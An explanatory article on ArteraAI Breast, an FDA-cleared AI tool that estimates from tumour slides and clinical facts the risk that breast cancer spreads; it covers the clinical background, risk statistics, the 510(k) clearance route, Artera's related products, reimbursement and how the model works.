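# ArteraAI Breast, the FDA-cleared AI test for the risk that breast cancer will spread

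## What is ArteraAI Breast, and which treatment decisions does it bear on?

ArteraAI Breast is a computer program that estimates how likely a breast cancer is to spread to distant organs in the years after surgery to remove it. It analyses scanned microscope slides of the removed tumour along with three facts supplied by the doctor (the patient's age, the size of the tumour, and whether the cancer had reached the nearby lymph nodes), then sorts the patient into a Low or High risk group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the program for the American market on 4 May 2026, after finding it substantially equivalent to a prostate cancer test from the same company. The FDA received the application on 19 December 2025 (FDA, 2026), so the review took about four and a half months.

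The company, Artera, launched in 2023 with $90 million from backers including Johnson & Johnson's venture capital arm, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. It announced the clearance on 6 May in a press release titled *The first and only FDA-cleared digital pathology–based risk stratification tool* (2026). The title is also the company's main commercial claim, and it is a narrow one. Tests that measure gene activity in the tumour have been used for the same patients for years, and in Europe a rival program that also works from slides, Stratipath Breast, carries a CE mark, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning with Routine Clinical Data for Recurrence Risk Stratification* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

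According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clearance covers adults with early-stage invasive breast cancer that is HR-positive and HER2-negative. Their lymph node status is classed as N0, meaning that the nodes near the breast contain no cancer, or N1, meaning limited spread, usually to one to three of them. They have had the tumour surgically removed, had no treatment for it before the operation, and have no known metastases. They and their doctors still have to decide on adjuvant therapy, the treatment after surgery that lowers the chance of the cancer coming back.

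### HR-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer

The cells of an HR-positive cancer have receptors for the hormones oestrogen or progesterone, which can drive the cancer's growth. HER2 is a protein that also promotes growth, and some breast cancers make too much of it. HER2-negative cancers do not, so in early disease doctors have no reason to treat them with trastuzumab or the other drugs that target HER2.

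HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer is the most common form of breast cancer. The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Breast Cancer* estimates that in 2026 about 321,910 women in the United States will be diagnosed with invasive breast cancer and about 42,140 women will die of breast cancer. Wu and colleagues put the HR-positive, HER2-negative share at over 70%, which would be about 225,000 American women a year. Fewer fit the FDA's description, because some already have metastases, have many affected lymph nodes, or take drugs before surgery.

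Surgery cannot remove breast cancer cells that have already spread to bone, liver or lung in numbers too small for any scan to show. If those cells grow, the patient develops distant metastasis, which doctors can often control for years but seldom cure. The main purpose of adjuvant therapy is to prevent distant metastasis, and ArteraAI Breast estimates the probability that it will occur.

*Reductions in recurrence in women with early breast cancer* (Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, 2024) gives the best figures on how often distant recurrence happens. It pooled individual records from 151 randomised trials, including those of 114,811 women with oestrogen receptor-positive cancer whose treatment plan included at least five years of hormone-blocking drugs. For women who entered the trials between 2000 and 2009, the risk of distant recurrence within ten years was 7.3% with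 no affected nodes, 14.7% with one to three, and 28.5% with four to nine, which is outside the FDA's description. The risks were higher for women who entered in the 1990s (10.1%, 19.9% and 39.6%). These women match ArteraAI Breast's patients only loosely, since about a tenth had HER2-positive tumours and many more had no recorded HER2 status.

In oestrogen receptor-negative cancer, about 80% of the recurrence risk falls in the first five years, but in receptor-positive cancer the group found a roughly constant risk each year, with no sign of a drop after year five. This explains much of why recurrences come late, because if the yearly risk hardly changes, the many years after the fifth will contain more recurrences than the first five. Why stray cells can lie dormant for a decade and then grow is not fully understood. *Ten-year clinical outcomes in N0 ER+ breast cancer patients* reports that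 among node-negative women whose doctors had used a gene-expression test to guide treatment, 49 of the 78 distant recurrences came after year five, even though the study counted only the first ten years.

The risk of distant spread becomes large over twenty years. An earlier analysis by the Trialists' Group, from 2017, followed women who had finished five years of hormone-blocking drugs without a recurrence. By year 20, the cancer had spread to distant organs in 13% of those with small tumours and no cancer in the lymph nodes, and in 41% of those with tumours of two to five centimetres and cancer in four to nine nodes. These percentages are probably too high for women diagnosed today. Two-thirds of the patients had taken only tamoxifen, an older drug, and half had an unknown HER2 status, according to *Extended Adjuvant Endocrine Therapy in Early Breast Cancer Patients*. In the 2024 analysis,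 the Trialists' Group put the long-term risk about a tenth lower. Even so, a test that predicted only five years ahead would miss about half of these patients' recurrences, and one that predicts ten years ahead still misses some.

### The choices after surgery

Nearly everyone with this cancer starts on endocrine therapy, drugs that block oestrogen (tamoxifen) or lower its level (aromatase inhibitors). The Trialists' Group reports that five years of it reduces the rate of distant recurrence and of death from breast cancer by about 40%. For postmenopausal women, five-year courses that include an aromatase inhibitor lower ten-year mortality by about two percentage points compared with tamoxifen alone, according to *Extended adjuvant aromatase inhibition after sequential endocrine therapy*.

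The harder decision is whether to add chemotherapy. It saves some patients' lives. Others, probably many more, go through months of nausea, hair loss and risk of infection without benefit, because their cancer would never have returned or returns despite the treatment. A few are left with lasting nerve damage or early menopause, and a very few with heart disease or leukaemia. American doctors already often decide against it. Of the 1,271 patients in the study that Artera submitted to the FDA, 832 had endocrine therapy alone and 292 had chemotherapy of some kind.

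Doctors can also make the endocrine treatment stronger. For patients at higher risk, they may add a CDK4/6 inhibitor (abemaciclib or ribociclib), a pill that interferes with cell division. Patients take it for two or three years, and it can cause diarrhoea or low white-cell counts. Bisphosphonates, which are bone-strengthening drugs, reduce recurrence in bone.

Another option is to extend endocrine therapy beyond five years. According to *The clinical usefulness of the CTS5*, the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommends up to ten years in total for women with node-positive cancer, and for node-negative cancer it advises weighing the benefit against side effects and cost. By the Trialists' Group's figures, a woman with clear nodes who stops after five years has a risk of roughly 0.9% a year, or 4.5% over the next five. Continuing removes about a quarter of that risk, so at most about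 one woman in a hundred benefits. With four to nine affected nodes, the five-year risk is about 13%, and reducing it by a quarter helps about three women in a hundred. The known harms to weigh against this are blood clots and cancer of the womb lining with tamoxifen, and thinning bones and fractures with aromatase inhibitors.

The proportional benefit is the same in both cases, but the absolute benefit is three times as large in the higher-risk case. This is why a risk estimate can inform treatment decisions. Everyone who takes the drug is exposed to its side effects, whatever her risk, so the lower her risk, the less benefit she gets in return for them.

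### What doctors already use

At diagnosis, doctors routinely estimate risk from the size of the tumour, the state of the lymph nodes, and the grade, which is a pathologist's judgement, by eye, of how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope. They also consider age, since younger women have a higher underlying risk. The state of the lymph nodes still strongly predicts recurrence after year five, but size and especially grade are less predictive by then, according to *Integration of Clinical Variables for the Prediction of Late Distant Recurrence*. That paper introduced CTS5, a formula for women who have just completed five years of endocrine therapy. It sorts them into three groups by their risk of late distant recurrence: less than 5%, 5 to 10%, and more than 10%. It requires no further laboratory work.

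Many patients also have a gene-expression test, in which a laboratory measures the activity of selected genes in the tumour. The best known, Oncotype DX, combines the activity of 21 genes into a Recurrence Score from 0 to 100, which doctors use mainly to decide whether to give chemotherapy. Such tests are expensive, and some clinics cannot get them. Artera is selling its test to meet that need, and the test requires only a slide the hospital has already made.

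ArteraAI Breast also uses three of the standard facts (age, tumor size and lymph node status) as inputs. Its result therefore partly reflects information the doctor already had, and good performance by the program as a whole does not by itself show that the image analysis performs well.

### Reading the numbers

The FDA puts the Low group's ten-year risk of distant metastasis at 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 4.7%. A **confidence interval** is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't reflect any differences between the study's patients and those in other hospitals.

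Of the 827 patients in the Low group, 15 developed distant metastases within ten years, which is 1.8%. The 2.8% figure is almost certainly higher because of **censoring**, which means that some patients were not followed for the full ten years. Some were diagnosed as late as 2019 and could have had no more than about seven years of follow-up when Artera applied in December 2025. Counting them as ten-year successes would be wrong, and excluding them would waste the data they did contribute. The standard remedy, the **Kaplan–Meier estimate**, includes each patient until her last check-up. Each time a cancer spreads, the method calculates the share of patients still under observation whose cancer did not spread then. It multiplies these shares together to estimate the chance of remaining free of metastasis. Late events count for more because fewer patients remain under observation.

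A **hazard ratio** is the rate at which an event occurs in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1 means no difference and 0.5 means half the rate. The Trialists' Group, for example, found a ratio of 0.68 for distant recurrence in women diagnosed in 2005–09 compared with 1990–99, after adjusting for differences in patients, tumours and treatment. A hazard ratio doesn't show how common the event is, so a drug with a ratio of 0.75 may prevent the event in one patient in a hundred or in one in ten.

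The last two measures show how well the test ranks patients by risk. The **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a patient whose cancer had spread by a given time, such as year five, got a higher score than a patient whose cancer had not. The **C-index** covers the whole follow-up period. It is the share of pairs in which the patient whose cancer recurred sooner had the higher score, counting only pairs where it is clear which patient that was. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

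Real tests for this disease have C-indexes well below 1. Joseph Sparano, an oncologist at Mount Sinai in New York, and his team checked the Recurrence Score in 1,621 patients from a large trial. Its C-index was 0.631 for recurrence overall and only 0.527 for distant recurrence after year five, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's news release *A Multimodal AI Model May Improve Recurrence Risk Stratification* (2025). The team was building a competing test. Doctors in the trial had also used the score to decide who got chemotherapy, which may have lowered its C-index. A C-index measures only how well a test ranks patients by risk, so doubling every patient's predicted risk would not change it.

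### Prognostic and predictive

A test is prognostic if it separates patients who will probably do well from those who will probably do badly under the treatment they receive. It is predictive if it identifies the patients in whom a particular treatment works better. The two are easy to confuse, and an invented example may help. Suppose that a randomised trial of some drug gives these results:

| Test result | Cancer spreads within ten years, without the drug | With the drug |
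|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| High | 20 in 100 | 15 in 100 |

The test is strongly prognostic, since High patients have five times the risk of Low patients. It is not predictive in the usual statistical sense, because the drug reduces risk by a quarter in both groups. If the drug had reduced risk by half in High patients and not at all in Low patients, the test would also have been predictive.

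A test that is only prognostic is still useful. The drug spares five in every hundred High patients but only one in every hundred Low patients, and many people would accept the side effects for the first gain but not for the second. But a doctor who reasons this way has to know that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in both groups. In the table, that knowledge came from a trial, and a study that only follows patients over time could not have provided it.

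According to the FDA's figures, High patients in Artera's study had a ten-year risk of the cancer spreading of 12.4% if they were on endocrine therapy alone and 17.0% if they had chemotherapy. Doctors presumably gave chemotherapy to the patients whose disease looked worse, so the difference shouldn't be read as evidence that chemotherapy spreads cancer. Without random assignment, the effect of the drug can't be cleanly separated from the reasons for choosing it.

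A Low result is a better guide to whether a patient needs chemotherapy than a High one. The 622 Low patients who had endocrine therapy alone had a ten-year risk of metastasis of 2.8%, with a confidence interval of 1.5% to 5.4%. If that figure is right for a given patient, even perfectly effective chemotherapy could lower her risk by at most about three percentage points, whether or not the test can predict who benefits from chemotherapy. These patients' doctors, too, had judged that they could do without chemotherapy, so the figure may make the test look somewhat better than it is. A High result shows that there is more risk to remove, but not that chemotherapy would remove it, since a dangerous tumour may also be resistant to treatment.

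A similar calculation applies to longer endocrine therapy. The FDA's overall five- and ten-year figures imply that a patient who reaches year five without metastasis has about a 2% risk of it over the next five years if her result was Low, and nearly 9% if it was High. If continuing the drugs cuts that risk by a quarter, it falls by about half a percentage point for a Low result and two points for a High one. This estimate is rough, and the one-quarter reduction comes from trials that didn't use the test.

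The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast to assist physicians with "prognostic risk-based decisions along with other clinicopathological factors". The indication does not mention chemotherapy, so it does not cover predicting who will benefit from it. Artera goes further in its press release, citing conference data with "the potential to inform chemotherapy benefit in certain patient populations". Conroy (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Stratification Tool in HR+/HER2– Invasive Breast Cancer*, reports the developers' stronger claim that in the NSABP B-20 trial, patients with a low score gained nothing from chemotherapy and those with a high score gained a great deal.

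## What did the FDA clear, and what does clearance permit?

Every FDA clearance includes a short statement of what the device is for, called the indications for use. In the United States, the maker may promote the device only for what that statement covers. The statement for ArteraAI Breast does not cover the claim about chemotherapy.

### The indication

ArteraAI Breast is cleared to analyse scanned slides of a resection specimen, which is the tissue a surgeon removes in the operation. The laboratory must have preserved the tissue in formalin, set it in paraffin wax and stained it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the purple and pink dyes that pathologists routinely use. The specimen must also be "treatment-naive", which rules out patients who took drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery. In its May press release, Artera (2026) says the software provides risk information "at the point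 of diagnosis". This overstates how early the test can be used, because doctors diagnose most breast cancers from a needle biopsy, and the cleared software can only analyse tissue removed later, in surgery.

The patients are adults with early-stage HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer, N0 or N1, who are candidates for standard adjuvant therapy. "Adults" includes men, who made up 11 of the 1,271 patients in Artera's study. The statement doesn't distinguish premenopausal from postmenopausal women, although the two groups often face different decisions about chemotherapy.

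For these patients, the software provides a risk score and the percentage risks of distant metastasis within five and ten years. The doctor's report also gives a Low or High label. Scores of 30 or below count as Low. According to the FDA's decision summary, the software uses the patient's score to look up the two percentages, which are the rates of metastasis observed in a group of patients in Artera's validation study.

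Doctors are to use the test's results along with "other" facts about the patient and the tumour. The word "other" matters because the score already includes tumour size, so a doctor who sees a High result and then worries more because the tumour is large has counted its size twice. The score doesn't include the tumour's grade, the patient's general health or the exact level of hormone receptors, so a doctor can weigh those separately. The FDA also warns that the software should be used alongside a complete standard evaluation.

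The indication doesn't cover predicting whether a patient will benefit from chemotherapy, choosing an endocrine drug, deciding how long to continue it, or deciding whether to add a CDK4/6 inhibitor or radiotherapy. It also doesn't cover using a Low result to decide that a patient can safely go without any treatment. The software doesn't estimate the risk that cancer will return in the breast itself or the risk of dying from breast cancer.

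These omissions restrict the company much more than they restrict doctors. The FDA regulates what a maker claims for its device and generally leaves treatment decisions to physicians. An oncologist may still use the prognosis to advise against chemotherapy, because a patient with a Low result has little risk to reduce. But Artera may not promote the cleared software as a way to identify the patients for whom chemotherapy works.

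Artera would have to submit a new application to add such a claim. The FDA (2026) told the company in its clearance letter that a major change in intended use requires one. Artera might also need a different kind of application, because ArteraAI Breast's legal category covers only estimates of prognosis.

### How a prostate test opened the way

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, only have to meet general rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, are the riskiest, and their makers must usually obtain premarket approval by submitting evidence that the particular device is safe and effective.

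A new type of device automatically goes into Class III, even if its risks are modest, because there is no older device to compare it with. The maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place the new type in Class I or II instead. Artera filed one for ArteraAI Prostate. This software analyses needle-biopsy slides from men aged 55 or older whose prostate cancer has not spread, and it estimates their ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from the disease. The FDA (2025) received the request on 25 November 2024 and granted it on 31 July 2025, under the number DEN240068.

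That order allowed Artera to sell the prostate software. It also created a new Class II device type, "software algorithm device analyzing digital images for cancer prognosis", now in section 864.3755 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Devices of this type "provide prognostic risk estimates in patients with previously diagnosed cancer" and do not make diagnoses. The definition does not specify an organ, so a breast test could fit the category from the start.

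The FDA identified two main risks for this type of device. The software may give a wrong result or no result, and a user may misread a correct one. The special controls address both risks. A maker must describe the data used to build the algorithm and show that results are reproducible. It must also test the software on patients whose data were not used to develop it and who resemble the people it is meant for, and report its performance in relevant subgroups. The label must explain the inputs and outputs and describe situations in which the software may fail.

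The controls are fairly strict about the independence of the test data, but they set no minimum accuracy. They don't require a maker to show that its software predicts better than an existing test or a doctor who knows the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status. They also don't require a trial in which some patients get the test and others don't, so a maker need not show that the test helps anyone live longer.

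Under the order, anyone who wants to sell a device of this type must still first submit a premarket notification, known as a **510(k)** after the section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires it. Artera's 510(k) for ArteraAI Breast, K254115, named ArteraAI Prostate as the **predicate**, the older device to which the new one is compared. The FDA took about eight months to review the prostate request and a little over half as long to review the breast application.

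In a 510(k) review, the FDA decides whether the new device is **substantially equivalent** to its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must show that the differences raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A breast test can have the same intended use as a prostate test because the FDA treats intended use as broader than the particular disease. Both programs use deep learning to analyse H&E slides of a cancer that a pathologist has already diagnosed, estimate the risk of distant metastasis, and help doctors make decisions based on that risk. The agency's side-by-side comparison lists these as similarities. The differences it lists are the cancer, the type of specimen (surgical tissue or needle biopsy) and the number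 of risk groups (two for breast, three for prostate).

In its comparison of the two products, the FDA describes the breast software as image analysis "plus clinical variables" and the prostate software as image analysis alone, but it lists both descriptions under similarities. This may be reasonable for the legal question, since adding a patient's age to a calculation hardly creates a new kind of danger. But the added clinical variables are probably the most important difference between the products for anyone who wants to know whether the image analysis works well.

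The FDA judged the breast test substantially equivalent to a prostate test by comparing their design and purpose. The comparison includes no accuracy figures, and substantial equivalence doesn't mean that the tests are equally accurate or that the two cancers behave alike. The special controls also required Artera to supply evidence from breast cancer patients, which it did with the study of 1,271 people.

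Another company with a slide-based breast test could now take the same route, naming either Artera product as its predicate instead of filing a De Novo request. Artera noted when the prostate order came out that the order created a category for future tools of this kind. The company's "first and only" claim for breast cancer was correct in May 2026, but it would no longer be correct if the FDA cleared a rival's test.

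### Cleared, not approved

The FDA cleared, but did not approve, ArteraAI Breast as a test of prognosis. It did not clear the test for guiding chemotherapy.

"Approval" properly refers to premarket approval, the route for Class III devices. The FDA's letter directs Artera to a regulation, "Misbranding by reference to premarket notification", that bars companies from suggesting that a 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval. The regulation doesn't bind journalists, and even people in the field use the words loosely. For example, Artera's announcement about its prostate software quotes Adam Cole, the founder of a pathology group, calling the De Novo authorisation an "approval".

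Clearance allows Artera to sell the software as long as it follows the general rules for devices. Artera must register with the FDA every year, follow the agency's manufacturing standards, report harmful events, and keep its labelling truthful. The algorithm is locked, so it does not learn from new patients. The FDA cleared a change plan at the same time, which allows Artera to add scanners without another application if it tests them first.

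The error about prediction is harder to spot. HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) correctly uses "cleared" but calls the product a "prognostic and predictive cancer test". The phrase probably comes from Artera's press release, which uses almost the same words to describe the company's tests in general, some of which do have predictive claims.

Reporters in May had little to check the release against. According to *Major News* (2026), a post on Discoveries in Health Policy, a blog about payment for medical tests, the FDA often takes weeks or months to publish its full reviews, and the 28-page summary for ArteraAI Breast was public by 31 July.

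### Three breast tests with similar names

Much of the remaining confusion comes from the fact that Artera has three breast cancer products, and two of them carry a chemotherapy claim.

The ArteraAI Breast Cancer Test is a laboratory-developed test, which means that one laboratory designs it and performs it on samples that doctors send in. Artera's laboratory in Jacksonville, Florida, is certified under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory quality, but Artera's web page *Rethink What's Possible in Breast Cancer Testing* states that the test "has not been cleared or approved" by the FDA. Doctors in every state except New York can order it. The same page calls the test "Validated as Predictive for Chemotherapy Benefit".

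The ArteraAI Breast Cancer Assay is the European version of the test. Artera (2026) announced on 21 April that it had received a CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The assay also has a UKCA mark, the British counterpart. Sectra, a medical imaging company, includes a description of the assay's use in its online marketplace. Most of the description closely resembles the FDA's indication, with the same kind of specimen, three clinical facts and two time horizons. But Sectra's *ArteraAI Breast Cancer Assay* adds that the risk group "has been shown to be predictive of chemotherapy benefit" in patients over 50 with N0 disease.

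| | ArteraAI Breast | ArteraAI Breast Cancer Test | ArteraAI Breast Cancer Assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | United States | United States, except New York | European Union and some neighbouring countries, United Kingdom |
| Status | FDA clearance | Laboratory-developed test, without FDA clearance or approval | CE and UKCA marks |
| Who runs it | Pathology laboratories with a suitable scanner | Artera's own laboratory | Pathology laboratories |
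| Chemotherapy claim | None | Yes, for node-negative patients aged 50 or older | Yes, for node-negative patients over 50 |

A sample report on Artera's website shows two curves for the risk of distant metastasis, with and without chemotherapy, across the whole range of scores. The curves are based on patients in the NSABP B-20 trial. Anyone who finds this report after reading about the clearance could easily mistake it for the output of the FDA-cleared software.

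The sample report with the chemotherapy graph belongs to the laboratory-developed test. Artera offers its sample reports on that test's web page and under that test's name. The contents also fit that test, since the FDA lists four items in the cleared software's report (the score, the risk group, and the five-year and ten-year risks), and none is a chemotherapy graph. Even the laboratory test does not provide the graph for every patient. Artera limits the predictive claim to node-negative patients aged 50 or older, and the explanatory notes for its other sample reports include no such graph.

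The two American versions also differ in smaller ways. For example, a score of exactly 30 counts as high risk in the laboratory test but as Low in the cleared software. This will affect few people, and patients so close to the cutoff have similar risks whichever side they fall on, but a doctor has to know which product a report came from.

The two products' percentages also come from patients who were treated differently. Artera derived the laboratory test's individual risk estimates from trial patients who had endocrine therapy alone. In the study behind the cleared software's percentages, doctors had treated patients as they saw fit, and 196 of the 444 High patients had received chemotherapy. If chemotherapy helped some of them, the risk without it would be higher than the percentage given for a High result. A doctor deciding whether to give chemotherapy wants to know the risk without it,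 so the laboratory test's estimate is more useful in this respect, provided the older trial patients resemble the doctor's patient.

Artera builds all three products on what it calls its multimodal AI platform. The cutoff near 30 suggests that the two American versions are closely related, but it does not establish that they run the same model. The FDA's clearance applies to the software in K254115, so Artera's claims for the laboratory test need separate evidence.

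### What a hospital needs

A hospital needs no new laboratory chemistry to run the cleared software, and the test uses up no tissue. The hospital does need a pathology department that scans its slides, and many departments still examine glass slides under a microscope. The scanner must be a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner or a Leica Aperio GT450 DX, set to 40x magnification.

A pathologist must first find cancer in the specimen and grade it. Staff scan the slides and check that each image is sharp and shows the whole piece of tissue. They upload the images of the slides that share the highest grade to Artera's web portal, along with the patient's age, tumour size, lymph node status and an anonymised identification number. The analysis runs on Artera's systems, so the hospital must be willing to send patient images to an outside company. When the report comes back, a pathologist confirms that the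 uploaded images contain cancer, reviews the report, and releases it to the doctor who ordered it.

A hospital without either scanner can't run the cleared version itself until Artera adds a scanner model that the hospital owns. Its doctors could order the laboratory-developed version, which the FDA has not cleared, from Jacksonville. Artera says it returns results within one or two days of receiving the specimen.

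### Price, insurance and guidelines

Artera's announcement of the clearance gives no price for the software, and the company's information for patients about the laboratory test does not include what it charges hospitals or insurers. Artera tells patients that their out-of-pocket cost for the test depends on their insurance plan, and it runs a financial assistance programme. Patients of doctors in its early access programme pay nothing.

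American doctors and hospitals bill insurers with codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The AMA's *Pathology/Laboratory and Molecular Pathology/MAAA/GSP CPT® Code Change Applications* (2026), an agenda for a May meeting, lists a request for a code for AI analysis of slides from HR-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer but doesn't name the applicant. In July the AMA published code 1106T, which covers algorithmic analysis of breast cancer slides to report five- and ten-year risks of distant metastasis. The code takes effect in January 2027, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA Releases Cat III Codes; CMS Prices New Digital Pathology Cat III* (2026).

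The description fits ArteraAI Breast closely, but any company whose breast test matches the wording can use the code. It is a Category III code, a temporary kind for new services whose use the AMA wants to track. Such a code gives laboratories an agreed way to report a service but doesn't guarantee coverage or any particular price, as Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA CPT Publishes "Summary of Panel Actions" for February Palm Springs Meeting* (2026) explains.

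Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, matters a good deal for this test because the median age in Artera's study was 62. Medicare has been paying for about ten software analyses of this kind as laboratory tests, from the same fee schedule as blood tests. In 2026 it proposed paying for them as a software service instead. Hospital outpatient departments would get a fixed price, and Medicare's regional contractors would decide what to pay elsewhere. Laboratory organisations widely objected, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026).

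For similar tests, Medicare has proposed hospital prices of $350.50 for each of two AI analyses of bladder cancer slides and $750.50 for one analysis of pancreatic cancer slides. Artera's laboratory-run prostate test has a hospital outpatient price of about $750. These prices are only a rough guide, because Medicare could set a different price for the breast code.

*CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Medicare issued its final rule for 2027 in early November, with the most disputed policies softened but largely intact. Those policies concerned drug discounts and payments to hospital clinics. Assuming that the software proposal survived in the same way, or putting a Medicare price on code 1106T, would be a guess. Private insurers make their own decisions, and neither an FDA clearance nor a billing code obliges them to pay.

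According to the FDA's summary, the results should support treatment decisions "within the recommended professional guidelines", but the summary doesn't name any. Artera uses nearly the same phrase for its laboratory test. This wording means that doctors should keep to the guidelines they already follow, not that any guideline recommends ArteraAI Breast.

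## How does the software turn a slide into a risk score?

An invented example shows how ArteraAI Breast turns a slide into a score. The patient is 58, her tumour measured 18 millimetres across, her lymph nodes were clear of cancer, and she took no cancer drugs before surgery.

### One case from surgery to report

Laboratory staff cut her tumour into blocks, shave very thin slices from them, and stain the slices on glass slides. The laboratory uploads only the slides with the highest grade of cancer. If the pathologist finds grade 2 cancer on three slides and grade 1 on the other two, the software receives only the three grade 2 slides.

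Grade determines which tissue the software analyses, but it isn't an input to the score. Pathologists sometimes disagree about grade, so two of them could send different slides for the same patient.

At 40x magnification, each pixel from the Philips scanner covers a square of tissue 0.25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. A 15 by 20 millimetre piece of tissue becomes an image of 60,000 by 80,000 pixels, or 4.8 billion in total, nearly 600 times as many as a 4K television shows. Philips scanners save images in the company's own format, which Artera's system converts before the analysis, while Leica's files need no conversion.

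The software computes a raw score from the slide images and the patient's age, tumour size and N0 status. A patient who scores 27, for example, gets a Low result. Her oncologist receives the report after a pathologist releases it. LabMedica's *FDA Clears AI Digital Pathology Tool for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* reports that results can be ready the same day. Sectra's *ArteraAI Breast* page lists the cleared version as available through the company's marketplace, so some hospitals can run the test from the system they already use to view slides.

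It is unclear how the software scores a patient with several slides. The FDA describes one raw score per patient but also says the report gives "the highest ArteraAI Breast risk category", which suggests that the software can produce more than one result and report the worst. If so, a patient with five slides has more chances of a High result than a patient with one. Artera's validation study required at least one slide per patient, showing the highest-grade tumour with the most tumour content, so many of its patients may have contributed only one.

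### What the percentages mean

A higher score means only that the software ranks the patient as more likely to develop distant metastasis. The scale has no natural unit, so a score of 27 doesn't mean a 27% risk.

To get percentages, Artera divided the 1,271 patients in its validation study into four bands by score and measured how often the cancer had spread in each. The invented patient falls in the band from 25 to 30, which held 364 people. Their risk of distant metastasis was 1.4% at five years and 3.5% at ten, so her report gives those figures. The software doesn't calculate a risk for her personally, so a woman of 80 with a different tumour and a score of 26 would get the same two percentages.

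The bands also produce a jump at the cut-off. A patient who scores 30 gets a ten-year figure of 3.5%, and one who scores 31 gets 13.1%, the rate for everyone who scores between 30 and 50. One point on the scale is very unlikely to nearly quadruple the risk. The true risk probably climbs gradually, so the printed figure is likely to be too low for patients just under the cut-off and too high for those just over it. Rescanning a slide can also move a borderline patient across the cut-off.

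Nobody in Artera's validation study scored above 68, but a few patients may. One of the 50 tumours in a separate repeatability study averaged 72 on the Philips scanner. The FDA doesn't explain which percentages such a patient would receive. The top band's figures are the obvious choice, but her risk could well be higher.

Artera's cleared breast software can report only four different pairs of percentages, but some of the company's other products give individual estimates. Its cleared prostate software reports an individual ten-year risk of metastasis for men in the Low and Intermediate groups, according to the FDA's summary for that device. The laboratory-developed breast test also gives individual estimates, as does the European assay, according to Sectra. Individual estimates are also based on what happened to other people, but they can change smoothly with the score.

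### How a network learns from tissue without being told the outcome

According to the FDA's summary, the software extracts features from the slides "using self-supervised learning", and its AI engine consists of "multiple building block models" that take in the images and the clinical facts. The summary doesn't specify the type of neural network, the size of the image pieces it processes, or the method for combining them.

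Artera has published the design of an early prostate cancer model, which shows one way to turn a slide into a risk score. Esteva, Feng and colleagues trained it on 16,204 slides from 5,654 men, as described in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning on randomized phase III clinical trials* (2022). The breast software may differ at any step.

A slide image is far too large for an ordinary neural network to process at once, so the prostate team cut the tissue into square patches of 256 by 256 pixels. At 20x magnification, each patch is roughly an eighth of a millimetre wide, enough for a small group of cells. A separate, simpler network discarded patches showing blank glass or slide flaws. To build this filter, the team labelled 3,661 patches by hand, and it correctly classified 97.6% of those they held back for testing.

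The next step was to turn each patch into a short list of numbers describing the tissue. Developers usually train a network on examples labelled with the right answer, which here would be whether the cancer later spread. But each patient has thousands of patches and only one outcome, and most of the patches probably have little to do with it. Artera's breast data also contained only 997 distant metastases, while ResNet-50, the network in the prostate model, has more than 20 million adjustable parameters. A network that large could memorise the patients whose cancer had spread.

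**Self-supervised learning** avoids the problem by giving the network a task that needs no outcomes. The prostate team's program made altered copies of a patch, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trained the network to tell whether two copies came from the same original patch. Because the exact shade of the stain changes from copy to copy, the network does better by relying on properties that survive the changes, such as the size and crowding of the cell nuclei.

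After this training, the network converted every patch into 128 numbers. The numbers have no names such as "nuclear size", but patches that look alike get similar numbers. Esteva and colleagues used these numbers to group about 10 million patches into 25 clusters and had a pathologist describe typical examples from each. The clusters show what kinds of tissue the network groups together, but not which kinds raise a patient's score. The team left that question for later work.

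Developers now train such networks on far more tissue. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026) describes a rival breast cancer test that uses a network trained in a similar way on more than two billion patches.

### From thousands of patches to one patient

The prostate model combined each man's patches by averaging their numbers. Judging from the totals, each man had about 1,800 usable patches, with 128 numbers per patch. The program averaged the first number across all his patches, then the second, and so on, to produce one set of 128 numbers for each patient.

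Averaging is hard to overfit, but it loses information. If 36 of 1,800 patches show a small area of aggressive cancer, they make up only 2% of the average, so the other patches can easily obscure them. The average also leaves out each patch's location, so aggressive cells at the tumour's edge count the same as those in its centre. Uploading only the highest-grade slides, as the breast software requires, should reduce the dilution somewhat.

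The rival breast test uses **multiple instance learning** instead. The developers attach the known outcome to the patient's whole collection of patches, and the model learns how to combine the patches. Many versions learn to give some patches more weight than others, which could help when the aggressive area is small. But this leaves more parameters to fit from the same limited number of metastases. Artera hasn't disclosed which approach ArteraAI Breast uses.

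In the last step, Esteva and colleagues added six clinical facts, including age and the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood, to the 128 image numbers. They fed the 134 numbers to CatBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The model learned from outcomes at this stage. The team trained six separate models, one for each outcome and time period, such as distant metastasis within ten years.

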